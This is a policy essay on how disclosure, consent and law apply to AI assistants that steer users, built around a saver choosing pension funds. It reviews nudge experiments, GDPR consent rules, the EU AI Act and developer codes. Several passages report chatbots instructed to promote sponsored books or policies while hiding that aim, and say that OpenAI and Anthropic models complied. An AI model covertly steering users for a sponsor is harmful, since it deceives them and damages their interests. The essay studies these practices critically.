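The participants also had reasons to comply. The most common task was to agree to answer extra survey questions for no pay, so the researcher who nudged them also stood to gain. In one disclosure, participants read that following the nudge would guarantee that "we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Online participants depend on researchers to approve their work and pay them, so such a message can easily sound like an instruction. In an experiment that Michaelsen cites, the disclosure message had its own effect, which was nominally larger than the default's. A disclosure can therefore act as a second nudge and hide any drop in the first nudge's effect.

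Among experiments on defaults with real consequences, Michaelsen found one in which disclosure clearly reduced the effect. In *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?* (2021), Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög gave 1,098 people 50 cents each to keep or donate to UNICEF. Without a nudge, 46.0% donated. When a full donation was preselected, 61.7% donated. When the researchers also explained the preselection, the share fell to 50.1%, so the explanation removed about three quarters of the default's effect.

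That result is fragile because each group had only about 160 people and the reported p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.05, right at the threshold for significance. Disclosure had no reliable effect on the experiment's two other nudges, a statement about how many people donate and a question about what is morally right. The wording of the disclosure may also have mattered. It described preselection as something companies often use to influence people and did not explain why the researchers wanted the donation, so readers could have taken it as a warning.

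### Labels and warnings on chatbots

In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues gave one group the kind of disclosure that online shops already use, warning them that the chatbot would promote some books and marking those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% of those who had no warning or labels. The difference was not statistically significant, though with groups of about 400 the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 1.

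The detection score, which combines noticing bias with identifying the favoured books, rose from 17.9% to only 35.1%, although the labels were on the screen throughout. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw that a book was sponsored without connecting the sponsorship to what the chatbot said about the book. The debriefing results support that explanation, because the share of participants who kept their book fell by 5 percentage points afterwards, as much as in the groups without labels. The chatbots sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

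Other disclosures have worked much better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. With no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, modelled on the disclosure that EU law now requires, it rose by 13.1 points. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, half the increase in the group with no disclosure.

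The AI label failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered one. The instructions, by contrast, led people to argue back more and rate the exchange as more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure was responsible, and they think its effect may weaken as people get used to it.

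*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a similar result from a warning of a few general sentences. Participants read that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. This more specific warning did no better than the general one, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two are equally effective.

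Openness about the type worked surprisingly well here, and the warning didn't measurably reduce people's trust in AI overall. But every chatbot in these experiments was used to persuade. Nobody has yet shown that people who read the warning can still accept good advice from an honest assistant. If the warning made Ruth ignore an accurate remark about fees, it would leave her worse off.

Warnings did less against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot always took their side. A banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but did not reliably change how right they thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The researchers warn that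 such labels could create "a false sense of protection". However, by the standard they set in advance, the result for how right people thought they were is inconclusive, because the data do not rule out a small benefit.

### The same result as good news and bad news

To compare these experiments, we can calculate how much of the influence disappeared after disclosure:

share of effect lost = 1 − (effect with disclosure ÷ effect without disclosure)

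| Experiment | What people learned | Effect without disclosure | Effect with disclosure | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues | The form has a default, and other people have the opposite one | 17 points | 10 points | 43% |
| Gråd and colleagues | Preselection can influence choices | 16 points | 4 points | 74% |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some books, with labels | 34 points | 29 points | 17% |
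| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |

(For the book experiment, the effect is the increase over chat placement, where the sponsored book came first but the chatbot didn't argue for it.)

Disclosure reduced the effect of Loewenstein and colleagues' default by 43%, and they concluded that defaults survive transparency. A warning reduced the effect of Orchinik and Rand's chatbots by 48%, and they concluded that a warning helps to protect people. Both conclusions are fair. An employer whose default helps most of its staff can explain it and still keep much of the benefit, and the average loss across many studies is close to zero. But when a saver is warned about a biased assistant, much of the harm will remain too, and a "Sponsored" label may leave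 nearly all of it.

Disclosure may also weaken a nudge more when the nudge doesn't serve the person. Someone who has been meaning to save for years has no reason to leave a pension plan when she learns that enrolment was automatic. In a hypothetical choice of apartment features that Michaelsen describes, disclosing a default reduced the number of people who accepted luxury extras but not the number who accepted environmentally friendly ones. Gråd and colleagues' default, which disclosure weakened the most, asked people to give away their own money. This pattern is encouraging but rests on very few experiments, and other studies of disclosed donation defaults found no loss of effect.

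Even then, people have to be able to act on what they learn. They can undo a default with one click, but to undo persuasion they have to find the arguments that the chatbot left out. People discussing housing policy often already know some arguments for the other side, which may be why warnings worked fairly well in the political experiments. Participants choosing between unfamiliar novels knew little about them beyond the chatbot's descriptions, and Salvi and colleagues had asked them not to look the books up online. Ruth is more like the book buyers, because she has never heard of any of her twelve funds. If she learns that one is sponsored, she still doesn't know what the other eleven cost.

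Most research on disclosed nudges concerns defaults with harmless or helpful aims, while the research on assistants concerns persuasion, often for someone else's benefit. Because both the method of influence and the motive differ, it is hard to say which explains the different results. An experiment could separate their effects by having the same assistant promote either the best fund for each user or the fund that pays its provider the most, with and without disclosure.

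### What disclosure is still for

Disclosure has other purposes besides weakening an influence, and each calls for a different form.

One purpose of transparency is respect. If Ruth knows that her employer chose the default fund, and why, she can treat it as a proposal and judge it, even if she ends up keeping it. For this she needs a short, plain statement at the moment of choice, before she decides, telling her that there is a nudge, what it is meant to do and who benefits. Michaelsen cites experiments in which people thought worse of a nudge's designer when they learned about the nudge only afterwards, but generally not when they were told in advance. Explaining the psychological mechanism matters less here, since few savers need to know how inertia works.

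Disclosure can also help people avoid being steered, but only if they have a better way to choose. For a default, a blank form may be enough, although the 11-point gap on Loewenstein and colleagues' second form shows that a first choice can influence the next one. For an assistant, the notice should come with a neutral alternative, such as a table of all twelve funds sorted by total cost, with no commentary from the assistant. Nobody yet knows how many people would use that alternative. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, everyone had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, and those who had seen its instructions wrote slightly more messages than the others.

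An outside audit requires much more detail than any user would read. An auditor needs the assistant's hidden instructions, the payments behind its recommendations, records of its answers and permission to run tests. Suppose the assistant puts one of three equally suitable funds first in 33% of its answers when nobody pays, and in 40% when that fund's provider pays. A user who sees one answer can't detect the difference. An auditor who asks the same question 1,000 times under each condition could measure the difference with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a 7-point gap would stand out. The auditor could also see confidential instructions that a company would refuse to publish.

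Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of the instructions and the models' behaviour. Audits are also needed to check the other disclosures, since, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, a statement of purpose depends on what the company chooses to report. But an auditor can't fully replace the watchful person in Bovens's argument. Bovens considers whether experts with special equipment could check broadcasts for subliminal images, and answers that people also want to be able to unmask manipulation themselves. A company could partly meet this wish by letting Ruth see, on request, which payments and which facts about her had affected an answer.

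The last purpose is deterrence, which can protect people who never read a disclosure. A company that expects its instructions to become public may decide not to write "promote the fund that pays us most". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who had seen the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The AI label had no such effect. To deter, a disclosure therefore has to name the organisation and its purpose, and reach people who can punish the organisation, such as regulators, journalists and customers.

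A badly designed disclosure rule could have the opposite effect. In the book experiment, the openly labelled chatbot persuaded 55.5% of people, against 40.7% for the one that hid its intentions, because hiding the aim also required toning down the sales talk. A company required only to add a "Sponsored" label could comply and still persuade as hard as it liked. If disclosure is voluntary, the public punishes a campaign that reveals its instructions but not a rival that keeps quiet. Both problems are reasons to make disclosure of purpose compulsory and to let auditors check it against what the assistant does.

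## What would count as consent to being steered

A company could tell Ruth exactly why her assistant put one fund first and still never ask whether she agreed to it. Asking for her consent would also let her say no. If she has validly agreed to a particular kind of steering, she has much less reason to complain about it later, even if someone else profits. Nudge units rarely asked the people they nudged for consent. An assistant could easily ask because it is already talking to its user, but not every "yes" would count as consent.

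### The conditions of consent

Much of the theory of consent comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a transaction in which one person agrees to what another will do to her "under a certain description". A patient who agrees to a blood test for anaemia hasn't agreed to a drug test, although the needle is the same. By similar reasoning, Ruth's consent to steering has to be:

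- informed, so that she knows what the assistant will do, why, and who benefits
- voluntary, so that she can refuse without losing something she needs
- specific, so that it covers a stated purpose and not whatever the company thinks of later
- revocable, so that she can stop the steering as easily as she allowed it

She must also be capable of making the decision, which is why children are a special case.

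The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets similar conditions when an organisation relies on consent to use personal data. It doesn't cover steering that uses no personal data, such as an assistant listing a sponsor's fund first for everyone, but it is a useful model because regulators have had to decide what counts as agreement online. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and continued use of a website. By that standard, an employee who stays in a pension plan after automatic enrolment hasn't consented to it. The default may still be legitimate, but it needs a justification other than consent.

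People can consent without words. A patient who sees the needle and holds out her arm has agreed to the blood test, because everyone understands the gesture. But Ruth doesn't agree to the assistant's sponsored recommendations by typing another question. Her continued use shows at most that she would rather have the assistant, with whatever steering she has noticed, than no assistant.

### What nudge units relied on instead

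A tax office doesn't ask taxpayers for permission to reword a reminder, and their permission might not mean much if it did. The EDPB thinks public authorities can rarely rely on consent, because citizens usually have no realistic alternative to dealing with them. It has the same doubt about employers, because staff may fear the consequences of refusing. Nudge units instead drew their authority from elected governments, and their defenders could cite surveys in which most people approved of nudges.

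For *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (2017), Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber asked roughly 1,000 people in each of eight countries whether they approved of 15 hypothetical policies, such as calorie labels in chain restaurants and automatic enrolment with a green electricity supplier. *Behavioral Economics and Public Opinion* reviews surveys from 18 countries and sorts the countries into three groups.

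| Response to the policies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strong majorities approve if a nudge fits most people's interests and values and has a legitimate purpose | Germany, Brazil, South Africa, United States |
| Overwhelming majorities approve of nearly every nudge | China, Mexico, South Korea |
| Majorities usually approve, but by much smaller margins | Denmark, Hungary, Japan |

People cared most about what a nudge was pushing them to do. The Marketing Society's *Go on, nudge me* reports that 80% of American respondents approved of automatic enrolment in pension plans and 74% approved of graphic warnings on cigarette packets. But 73% opposed a default that would donate $50 from a person's tax return to the Red Cross unless they opted out.

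The surveys recorded only approval or disapproval, so a weak opinion counted as much as a strong one. In four of the eight countries, Sunstein and colleagues couldn't recruit enough people with little education and had to give more weight to the answers of those they found. They also thought some people in authoritarian countries might be afraid to disapprove, even anonymously. *Trusting Nudges*, a survey in five countries, found that approval rose with trust in public institutions. Someone who accepts a nudge from a health ministry might therefore reject the same nudge from a technology company.

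Even an accurate survey can't show that any particular person consented. If 80% of people approve of automatic enrolment, they can't agree to it on behalf of the other 20%. Majorities can also approve of manipulation. The list of policies included subliminal cinema advertisements against smoking and overeating. Sunstein and colleagues expected people to reject these, but in some countries most people didn't. Surveys like these can still help officials avoid nudges that most people would resent.

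### Why an ethics board waived consent

Researchers normally ask people before experimenting on them, but nobody asked the patients in the UCLA Health vaccination trials. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first 93,354 adults in the trial of the first reminder. UCLA Health automatically enrolled patients who were eligible for the vaccine, could receive text messages and had not yet booked or had a first dose. It sent reminders to a random four fifths and none to the rest. The university's ethics board approved the trial and waived informed consent.

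UCSF's *Waiving Informed Consent* sets out the conditions for such a waiver under US federal rules:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do without that either.
- The waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, researchers give participants more information afterwards.

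A vaccination reminder fits these conditions fairly well. Patients could ignore it, and those who didn't get one had already received an invitation and could still book. Asking patients for consent would also have spoiled the comparison, because the request itself would have reminded them about vaccination.

Another reason to waive consent is that volunteers differ from everyone else. *Short Message Service Reminder Nudge for Parents and Influenza Vaccination Uptake*, a trial in children whose medical conditions put them at special risk, justifies its waiver by noting that the waiver kept every child in the trial, including those whose families opposed vaccination. This makes the result more representative, but those families were also probably the most likely to refuse if asked.

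Dai and colleagues also tested the same messages online with 3,181 people who had consented, but those results would have misled UCLA Health. An informational video slightly increased stated interest in vaccination online but made no detectable difference among real patients. The phrase "claim your dose" had no detectable effect online but raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 1.1 percentage points. The results probably differed mainly because the online questions were hypothetical, not because the participants had consented. Still, the contrast shows why researchers want to test nudges on people making real decisions.

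A patient might object more to the "claim your dose" message than to a plain reminder, because the researchers wrote it to make her feel that the vaccine was already hers. Some of the additional patients vaccinated at UCLA Health after a reminder would have been vaccinated elsewhere without one, since Dai and colleagues found a smaller rise when they counted vaccinations at any location. None of the five conditions addresses who gains from the steering. That hardly matters for a vaccine in a pandemic, but it would matter if a company used the same reasoning to justify experiments on its customers.

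### Four hard cases

Omar tells his assistant to make him run three times a week and to accept no excuses. His consent is about as good as consent can be, because he chose both the goal and the method. It covers reminders and appeals to his own reasons for running, but not a recommendation for a sponsor's shoes.

One wet morning Omar types, "Leave me alone." He may be withdrawing his consent, or making the kind of excuse he told the assistant to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "waiveable waivers", in which a patient lets doctors decide for her until she asks to take back control. Omar's assistant could work similarly, reminding him once of what he asked for and stopping if he repeats himself. He might prefer a stricter arrangement that takes a day's notice to cancel, but he always needs some way out. Asking the assistant to lie to him, for example about how far his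 friends have run, is riskier. Once he has allowed some lies, he can't tell which statements are true, so he is in a poor position to judge whether to withdraw his permission.

Suppose a shopper clicked "I agree" on terms of service saying that results "may include promoted products". The European Data Protection Board doesn't accept consent to the use of personal data when it is given in the same click as agreement to general terms. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when a person doesn't understand everything the other side ought to disclose. The shopper could hardly complain if she had ignored one clear sentence on the screen. But if the sentence was on the twelfth page of a legal document, she never had a fair chance to understand it.

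Even if she read it, she agreed to see promoted products, not to the tactics of the chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, which attached warnings mainly to unsponsored books. Her agreement also isn't voluntary in the EDPB's sense if her only alternative is to give up the assistant. A paid version without promotions could give her a real choice, but not if it cost much more, because the EDPB counts substantial extra costs as pressure.

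Suppose a company runs an undisclosed experiment in which it puts a sponsor's pension fund first for a random half of its users and records how many switch to it. The company says in its terms that it uses conversations for "improving user experience", which the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026) gives as an example of a purpose too vague for valid consent. In one of the board's earlier examples, subscribers let a cable network use their viewing habits to suggest films. If the network later wants to use the same data for targeted advertising, it has to ask them again.

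The company could reply that it is free to change the ranking for everyone without permission, so it should be free to test the change on half of them. This is a good argument for comparing two honest explanations of a fee, since the risk is small and either could have been the normal version. It doesn't justify testing the sponsored fund, because steering all users towards a worse pension would also be wrong, and the risk isn't small when a bad fund can cost a saver money for decades. The company could instead do as Salvi and colleagues did. They recruited people who had already agreed to take part in studies involving deception, got approval from a university ethics board, and explained the experiment afterwards.

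When an online service for children relies on consent to use their data, the GDPR lets children give it themselves from the age of 16, though countries can lower that age to as little as 13. For younger children, a parent has to agree, and the company has to make reasonable efforts to check that they did. Whether a 14-year-old can consent therefore depends on the EU country. An age limit is easy to apply, but it is only a rough guide to whether a child understands that a friendly character is trying to sell her something.

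A parent can reasonably let an assistant remind a ten-year-old to practise the piano. That permission doesn't cover the assistant pleading with the child not to log off, and the child's own wish to stop should count. Parents can decide for their children because they are supposed to protect them, so their permission is a poor justification for steering that benefits only the company.

### Approval after the fact

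Users may be satisfied with a result only because they don't know how they were steered, so a company can't rely on their satisfaction in place of consent. In the persuasion conditions of the book experiment, about 5 percentage points fewer people kept their book once they knew which books were sponsored. Those who changed their minds had apparently chosen on terms they rejected once they understood them, but it is harder to say what those who kept their books approved of.

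Readers could exchange the book only for a dollar, even if they now wanted a different book. They learned which books were sponsored, but not whether the chatbot's warnings about the others had been fair. The 5-point fall includes people who had picked an unsponsored book and had little reason to reconsider, so the fall was probably larger among those who had picked a sponsored one.

The fall was just as large among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels from the start, so a company can't assume that a customer who saw a label gave informed consent to the persuasion that came with it.

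Approval is even weaker evidence if the steering helped produce it. Suppose a company steers 1,000 randomly chosen savers to fund A and another 1,000 to fund B, and a year later 90% of each group say they are happy. These answers would give no reason to prefer either fund, because people seem content with whatever they have. If 90% approved of fund A and only 60% of fund B, we would learn something about the funds. Disapproval is more informative than approval here because it goes against the steering.

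A fairer test would explain the steering to savers, show them all the funds with their costs, and make them choose again with nothing preselected. Those who picked the same fund would have validly agreed to hold it from then on. They still wouldn't have consented to the original steering, because consent has to come while a person can still prevent what she is agreeing to.

### When people click through every request

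If assistants had to ask for consent every time they ranked or described something, many users would soon press "yes" without reading, and the request would become another default. Cookie banners, which ask website visitors for permission to track them, suggest this worry is justified. In 2020 the European Data Protection Board warned of "click fatigue", in which people receive so many requests that they stop reading them.

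GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform* cites research by the privacy campaign group noyb suggesting that only 3–10% of users actively want tracking, while banner designs can push consent rates as high as 90%. These figures come from a group that campaigns against the banners, but even if three times as many users wanted tracking, most of those who accepted it on a banner with a 90% consent rate would not want it.

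In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people set their cookie preference once, for example in a browser, which would pass it on to every website. After a refusal, a site would have to wait six months before asking again. According to CADE's *EU cookie compliance faces pressure as regulators tighten scrutiny and reform stalls*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the browser signal from its draft in June 2026, though it still has to agree a final text with the European Parliament. Some critics feared that the signal would create new gatekeepers, Euronews (2026) reports. Others warned that a single setting for the whole web might break the GDPR's rule that consent must be specific, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*.

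Assistants face the same dilemma. If they ask about every use, users stop reading the questions, but if they ask only once, the answer covers things the user never considered. One solution is to tie consent to a goal the user states. Suppose Ruth says she wants a cheap fund that tracks world share prices, avoids arms manufacturers and can stay untouched for thirty years. The assistant can then shortlist, rank and argue for funds without asking each time, because all of this serves the purpose she gave. The EDPB likewise allows one consent to cover several operations with the same purpose. Promoting a sponsor's fund serves a different purpose, so the assistant would have to ask about it separately.

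The system would also ask for consent again when the stakes are high. When it asks Ruth to approve a pension transfer, for example, it should point out anything that departs from her stated goal. Such requests would be rare, so she would have more reason to read them. The EDPB also recommends renewing consent at appropriate intervals, and a goal Ruth set at 30 may no longer suit her at 50.

This approach works less well when the goal is vague, since "sort out my pension" could authorise almost anything. The assistant's questions can also shape the goal. If the assistant drafts the goal and Ruth only taps "yes", she has accepted another default, so it would be better for her to write the goal in her own words.

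Companies could check whether people read high-stakes confirmation requests. With users' advance permission, an assistant could occasionally show a confirmation that names the wrong fund, and cancel the transfer if the user approves it. If most users approved the wrong fund, the confirmation would be giving them little protection.

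## Rules and tests for assistants that steer

Labels and consent requests depend on Ruth to read them, understand them and act on what she learns. Lawmakers can instead limit what the company behind her assistant may do. Suppose the company earns a commission on one of her twelve funds, and the assistant lists that fund first, argues for it and leaves out its exit fee. Several laws already apply to conduct like this, and developers have made their own promises, but both leave gaps.

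### What the law already forbids

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct ban on manipulation by AI. Under Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, a regulator would have to show four things about Ruth's assistant:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
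- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Leaving out the exit fee could meet the first three conditions. For the fourth, suppose the promoted fund also charges half a percentage point more a year. If Ruth pays in £200 a month for thirty years and the cheaper fund grows by 5% a year after charges, she would end up with about £166,000 in the cheaper fund or £152,000 in the promoted one. The Act's preamble counts damage to financial interests as harm, so a regulator could reasonably call that loss significant. But the preamble also says that lawful, ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, and the company would surely cite that. A bad restaurant recommendation would almost never meet the fourth condition.

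Fines for breaking this ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban can also apply to agents. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the EU's help desk for the Act has confirmed that the ban may be relevant to how companies design them.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. This transparency duty for chatbots would not help Ruth, because she already knows she is talking to one and the duty doesn't require the company to name a sponsor.

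Older consumer law goes further. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans companies from leaving out information that consumers need to make an informed decision, which could include the exit fee. It also bans, in all cases, search results that hide a payment for a higher ranking. If the commission was a payment for first place, and courts treated an assistant's shortlist as search results, a regulator wouldn't have to prove harm.

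American law would probably prohibit the same two omissions. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. In 2013 the FTC told search companies to clearly distinguish ads from other results, and said that a voice assistant should read the disclosure aloud. But a company could meet these rules with a clear "Sponsored" label and keep most of its persuasive power.

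In the UK, where Ruth lives, the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on AI agents in March 2026, Black reports in *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers*. Under that guidance, consumer law covers what a company's agent does in the same way as the company's other conduct.

None of these laws deals well with steering that involves no lies or payment. Zac and Gal note that consumer law has traditionally focused on false claims, omissions and recognisable advertising, while assistants influence people through which products they show and how they describe them. The ordinary chatbots in their shopping experiment led people to spend more by favouring well-known brands, and it is unclear which rule that would break.

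### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would keep the directive's main rules and apply directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text before it becomes law, and companies would have 12 months from its entry into force to comply, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

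Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU already has a similar rule for online platforms, but this one would cover every company that sells to consumers online. An annex lists ten dark patterns that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add more without a new law. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches. The proposal keeps the existing exception that lets countries set stricter rules for financial services.

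The newest part concerns agents. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech trade magazine CIOtrends, explains that users would have to choose one of three settings when they first use an agent:

- They approve every contract the agent proposes.
- They approve only certain contracts, for example those above a price they set.
- They approve nothing, and the agent makes contracts on its own.

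Users could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to give basic information, including the price and who the seller is. A separate disclosure duty is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents" that secretly serve someone else.

These rules would suit Ruth's case well, but they may not apply to it, because moving money between funds in a scheme she already belongs to may not count as a new contract. It is also unclear how courts would apply a ban on manipulative interfaces to a conversation with a neutral layout but slanted arguments. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they use AI agents.

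In March 2026, before the text appeared, business associations objected in DigitalEurope's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the plans contradicted the EU's commitments to simpler rules and competitiveness. Researchers quoted in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) view the plans more favourably, provided that regulators enforce the law consistently.

### What developers promise

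Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, an assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda. Selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts count as steering. The models are also not supposed to treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them affect what the answers say, according to Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything*. The conversation still determines which advertisement appears, so a question about furnishing a new home might bring up one for a sofa.

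The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also rules out creating a false impression through selective emphasis or statements that are only technically true, which would cover the missing exit fee. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, that is a warning sign. Thaler and Sunstein set a similar test for governments, asking them to use only nudges they would defend in public. In February 2026, Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of advertising.

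Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, is more useful for agents that act for users than for assistants that advise them. The trade publication THE Journal reported that the draft puts human control above finishing a task. An agent that followed it should not transfer Ruth's pension unless she has approved the move.

A company can rewrite its own promises, although in the United States breaking a public promise to consumers can count as deception. A bigger weakness is that other businesses build products on these models and give them instructions. A rule against the assistant pursuing its own agenda doesn't clearly stop it from pursuing the agenda of a pension provider that pays to use the model. Anthropic lets such businesses restrict what Claude discusses but not turn it against users' basic interests, and someone has to judge when a sales pitch does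 that.

In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic followed instructions to promote sponsored books and to hide that they were doing so. The Claude model tested came out before Anthropic published its constitution, so later models might refuse. Regulators could check this by repeating the experiment with each new model.

### What nudge units ask of themselves

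Behavioural scientists have written ethical codes for governments that nudge. The OECD's principles of 2022 ask teams to consider ethics at every stage of a project, from choosing the problem to extending a policy that worked. Another code, FORGOOD, by the behavioural scientists Leonhard Lades and Liam Delaney, consists of seven questions:

- Fairness: does the nudge harm some groups more than others?
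- Openness: is it visible or hidden?
- Respect: does it respect people's autonomy, dignity and privacy?
- Goals: does it have a good and legitimate purpose?
- Opinions: do people accept the purpose and the method?
- Options: would another policy work better?
- Delegation: do the people who design it have the right and the ability to do so?

The developers' documents cover openness and respect in much more detail than fairness, options and delegation. For Ruth's assistant, a fairness review would check whether savers with small pots get the worst recommendations. A review of options would check whether a plain table of costs would help savers as much as a persuasive assistant does. Delegation is the hardest question, because nobody elected the company. But a team can answer all seven of FORGOOD's questions in its own favour, and the company promises have the same weakness.

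In its 2025 report on AI, the Behavioural Insights Team recommends "influence transparency", including labels that show when an assistant is using a particular persuasive technique. It also wants companies to test whether their models could manipulate users or make them dependent. An assistant should give more weight to a stated goal, such as saving for retirement, than to a user's repeated enthusiasm for risky shares. If conversations about investment drift towards higher risk, the assistant should point this out and ask whether the user has changed her strategy.

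An assistant that encourages reflection also steers people. In an experiment described in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Adapt* (2025), almost 4,000 adults judged two ways of saving five people from a train at the cost of one life: pulling a lever to divert the train, and pushing a person in front of it. Without AI, approval was 71 percentage points higher for pulling the lever. With an assistant designed to prompt reflection instead of giving answers, the gap was 56 points. The team suggests that the assistant made people's judgments more consistent and more focused on the number of lives saved. Some people would welcome that change and others would object, so even a reflective assistant needs testing to see which way it moves people's judgments.

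The team also wants developers to publish and update their models' constitutions, and wants governments to hold citizens' assemblies on AI and respond formally to the results. It helped Meta run a forum in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed how AI should treat users, and participants came to favour more transparency and stronger labelling. Such forums could help show which kinds of steering people accept. But the team sells its services to technology companies, so it has an interest in recommending more consultation and trials.

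### Fixing the user or fixing the system

Labels, reflective prompts and lessons in spotting manipulation all try to help individuals cope. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had both worked on such measures, argue in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) that this approach has led policy astray. They call it the "i-frame", which attributes social problems to individual weakness, and contrast it with the "s-frame", which attributes them to rules, prices and incentives.

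Chater and Loewenstein argue that measures aimed at individuals usually have small effects and draw attention and support away from changes to the system. They argue that this gives companies that profit from the present system a reason to promote such measures, as BP did when it popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint. As evidence that individual measures reduce support for changes to the system, they could point to 2019 experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, in which people who could choose a green energy default became less supportive of a carbon tax.

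Defenders of nudging reply that honesty about effect sizes may solve the problem, since support for the tax recovered in those same experiments when people learned how little the default would achieve and the tax seemed less costly. They also note that some policies combine a default with a change to the system, such as the British law that requires employers to enrol their staff in a pension and contribute to it. And measures aimed at individuals can help people during the years it takes to pass a law.

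These replies show that the two approaches can be combined, but they don't answer the third step. The Digital Fairness Act shows why that step matters. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) examines the Act's rules on features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and some AI interactions. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default for everyone, but it largely settled for requiring an off switch, partly because the stricter rule would have disrupted business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects companies to make the controls tiresome and people to then blame the law, as happened with cookie banners.

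For Ruth's assistant, the individual fix is to label the sponsored fund, and the system fix is to keep payments separate from the advice. The book experiment allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. A warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 6 percentage points, while removing the sales talk lowered it by about 34. Salvi told Swissinfo that it is hard to trust a chatbot not to manipulate people unless advertising is structurally separated from answers and outside auditors have access.

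Disclosing a conflict of interest can make human advisers give worse advice. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers knew this would be disclosed, they exaggerated more. The people they advised allowed for this, but not enough. Disclosure may not affect a model this way, but it might make the managers who write its instructions feel freer to exaggerate.

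The UK has already tried separation with human advisers. Since the end of 2012, its financial regulator has banned product providers from paying commission to advisers on most new investment advice. A review the regulator published in 2014 found that sales of products that used to pay high commissions had fallen. But savers now have to pay for advice themselves, and fewer than one adult in ten takes regulated financial advice in a given year. The ban isn't the only reason, since many people never had an adviser, but the UK's experience suggests that unbiased advice can be too expensive for the people who need it. An assistant costs far less per conversation than a human adviser, so the same rule should exclude fewer people.

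### A graded standard

A single strict rule for every recommendation would be excessive, and a single mild one would leave Ruth's pension exposed. How strict the rules should be depends on the stakes, on whether anyone else profits from the user's choice, and on whether the assistant argues for an option or merely lists it. The stakes can be estimated:

average loss per user = share of users moved × loss to each user moved

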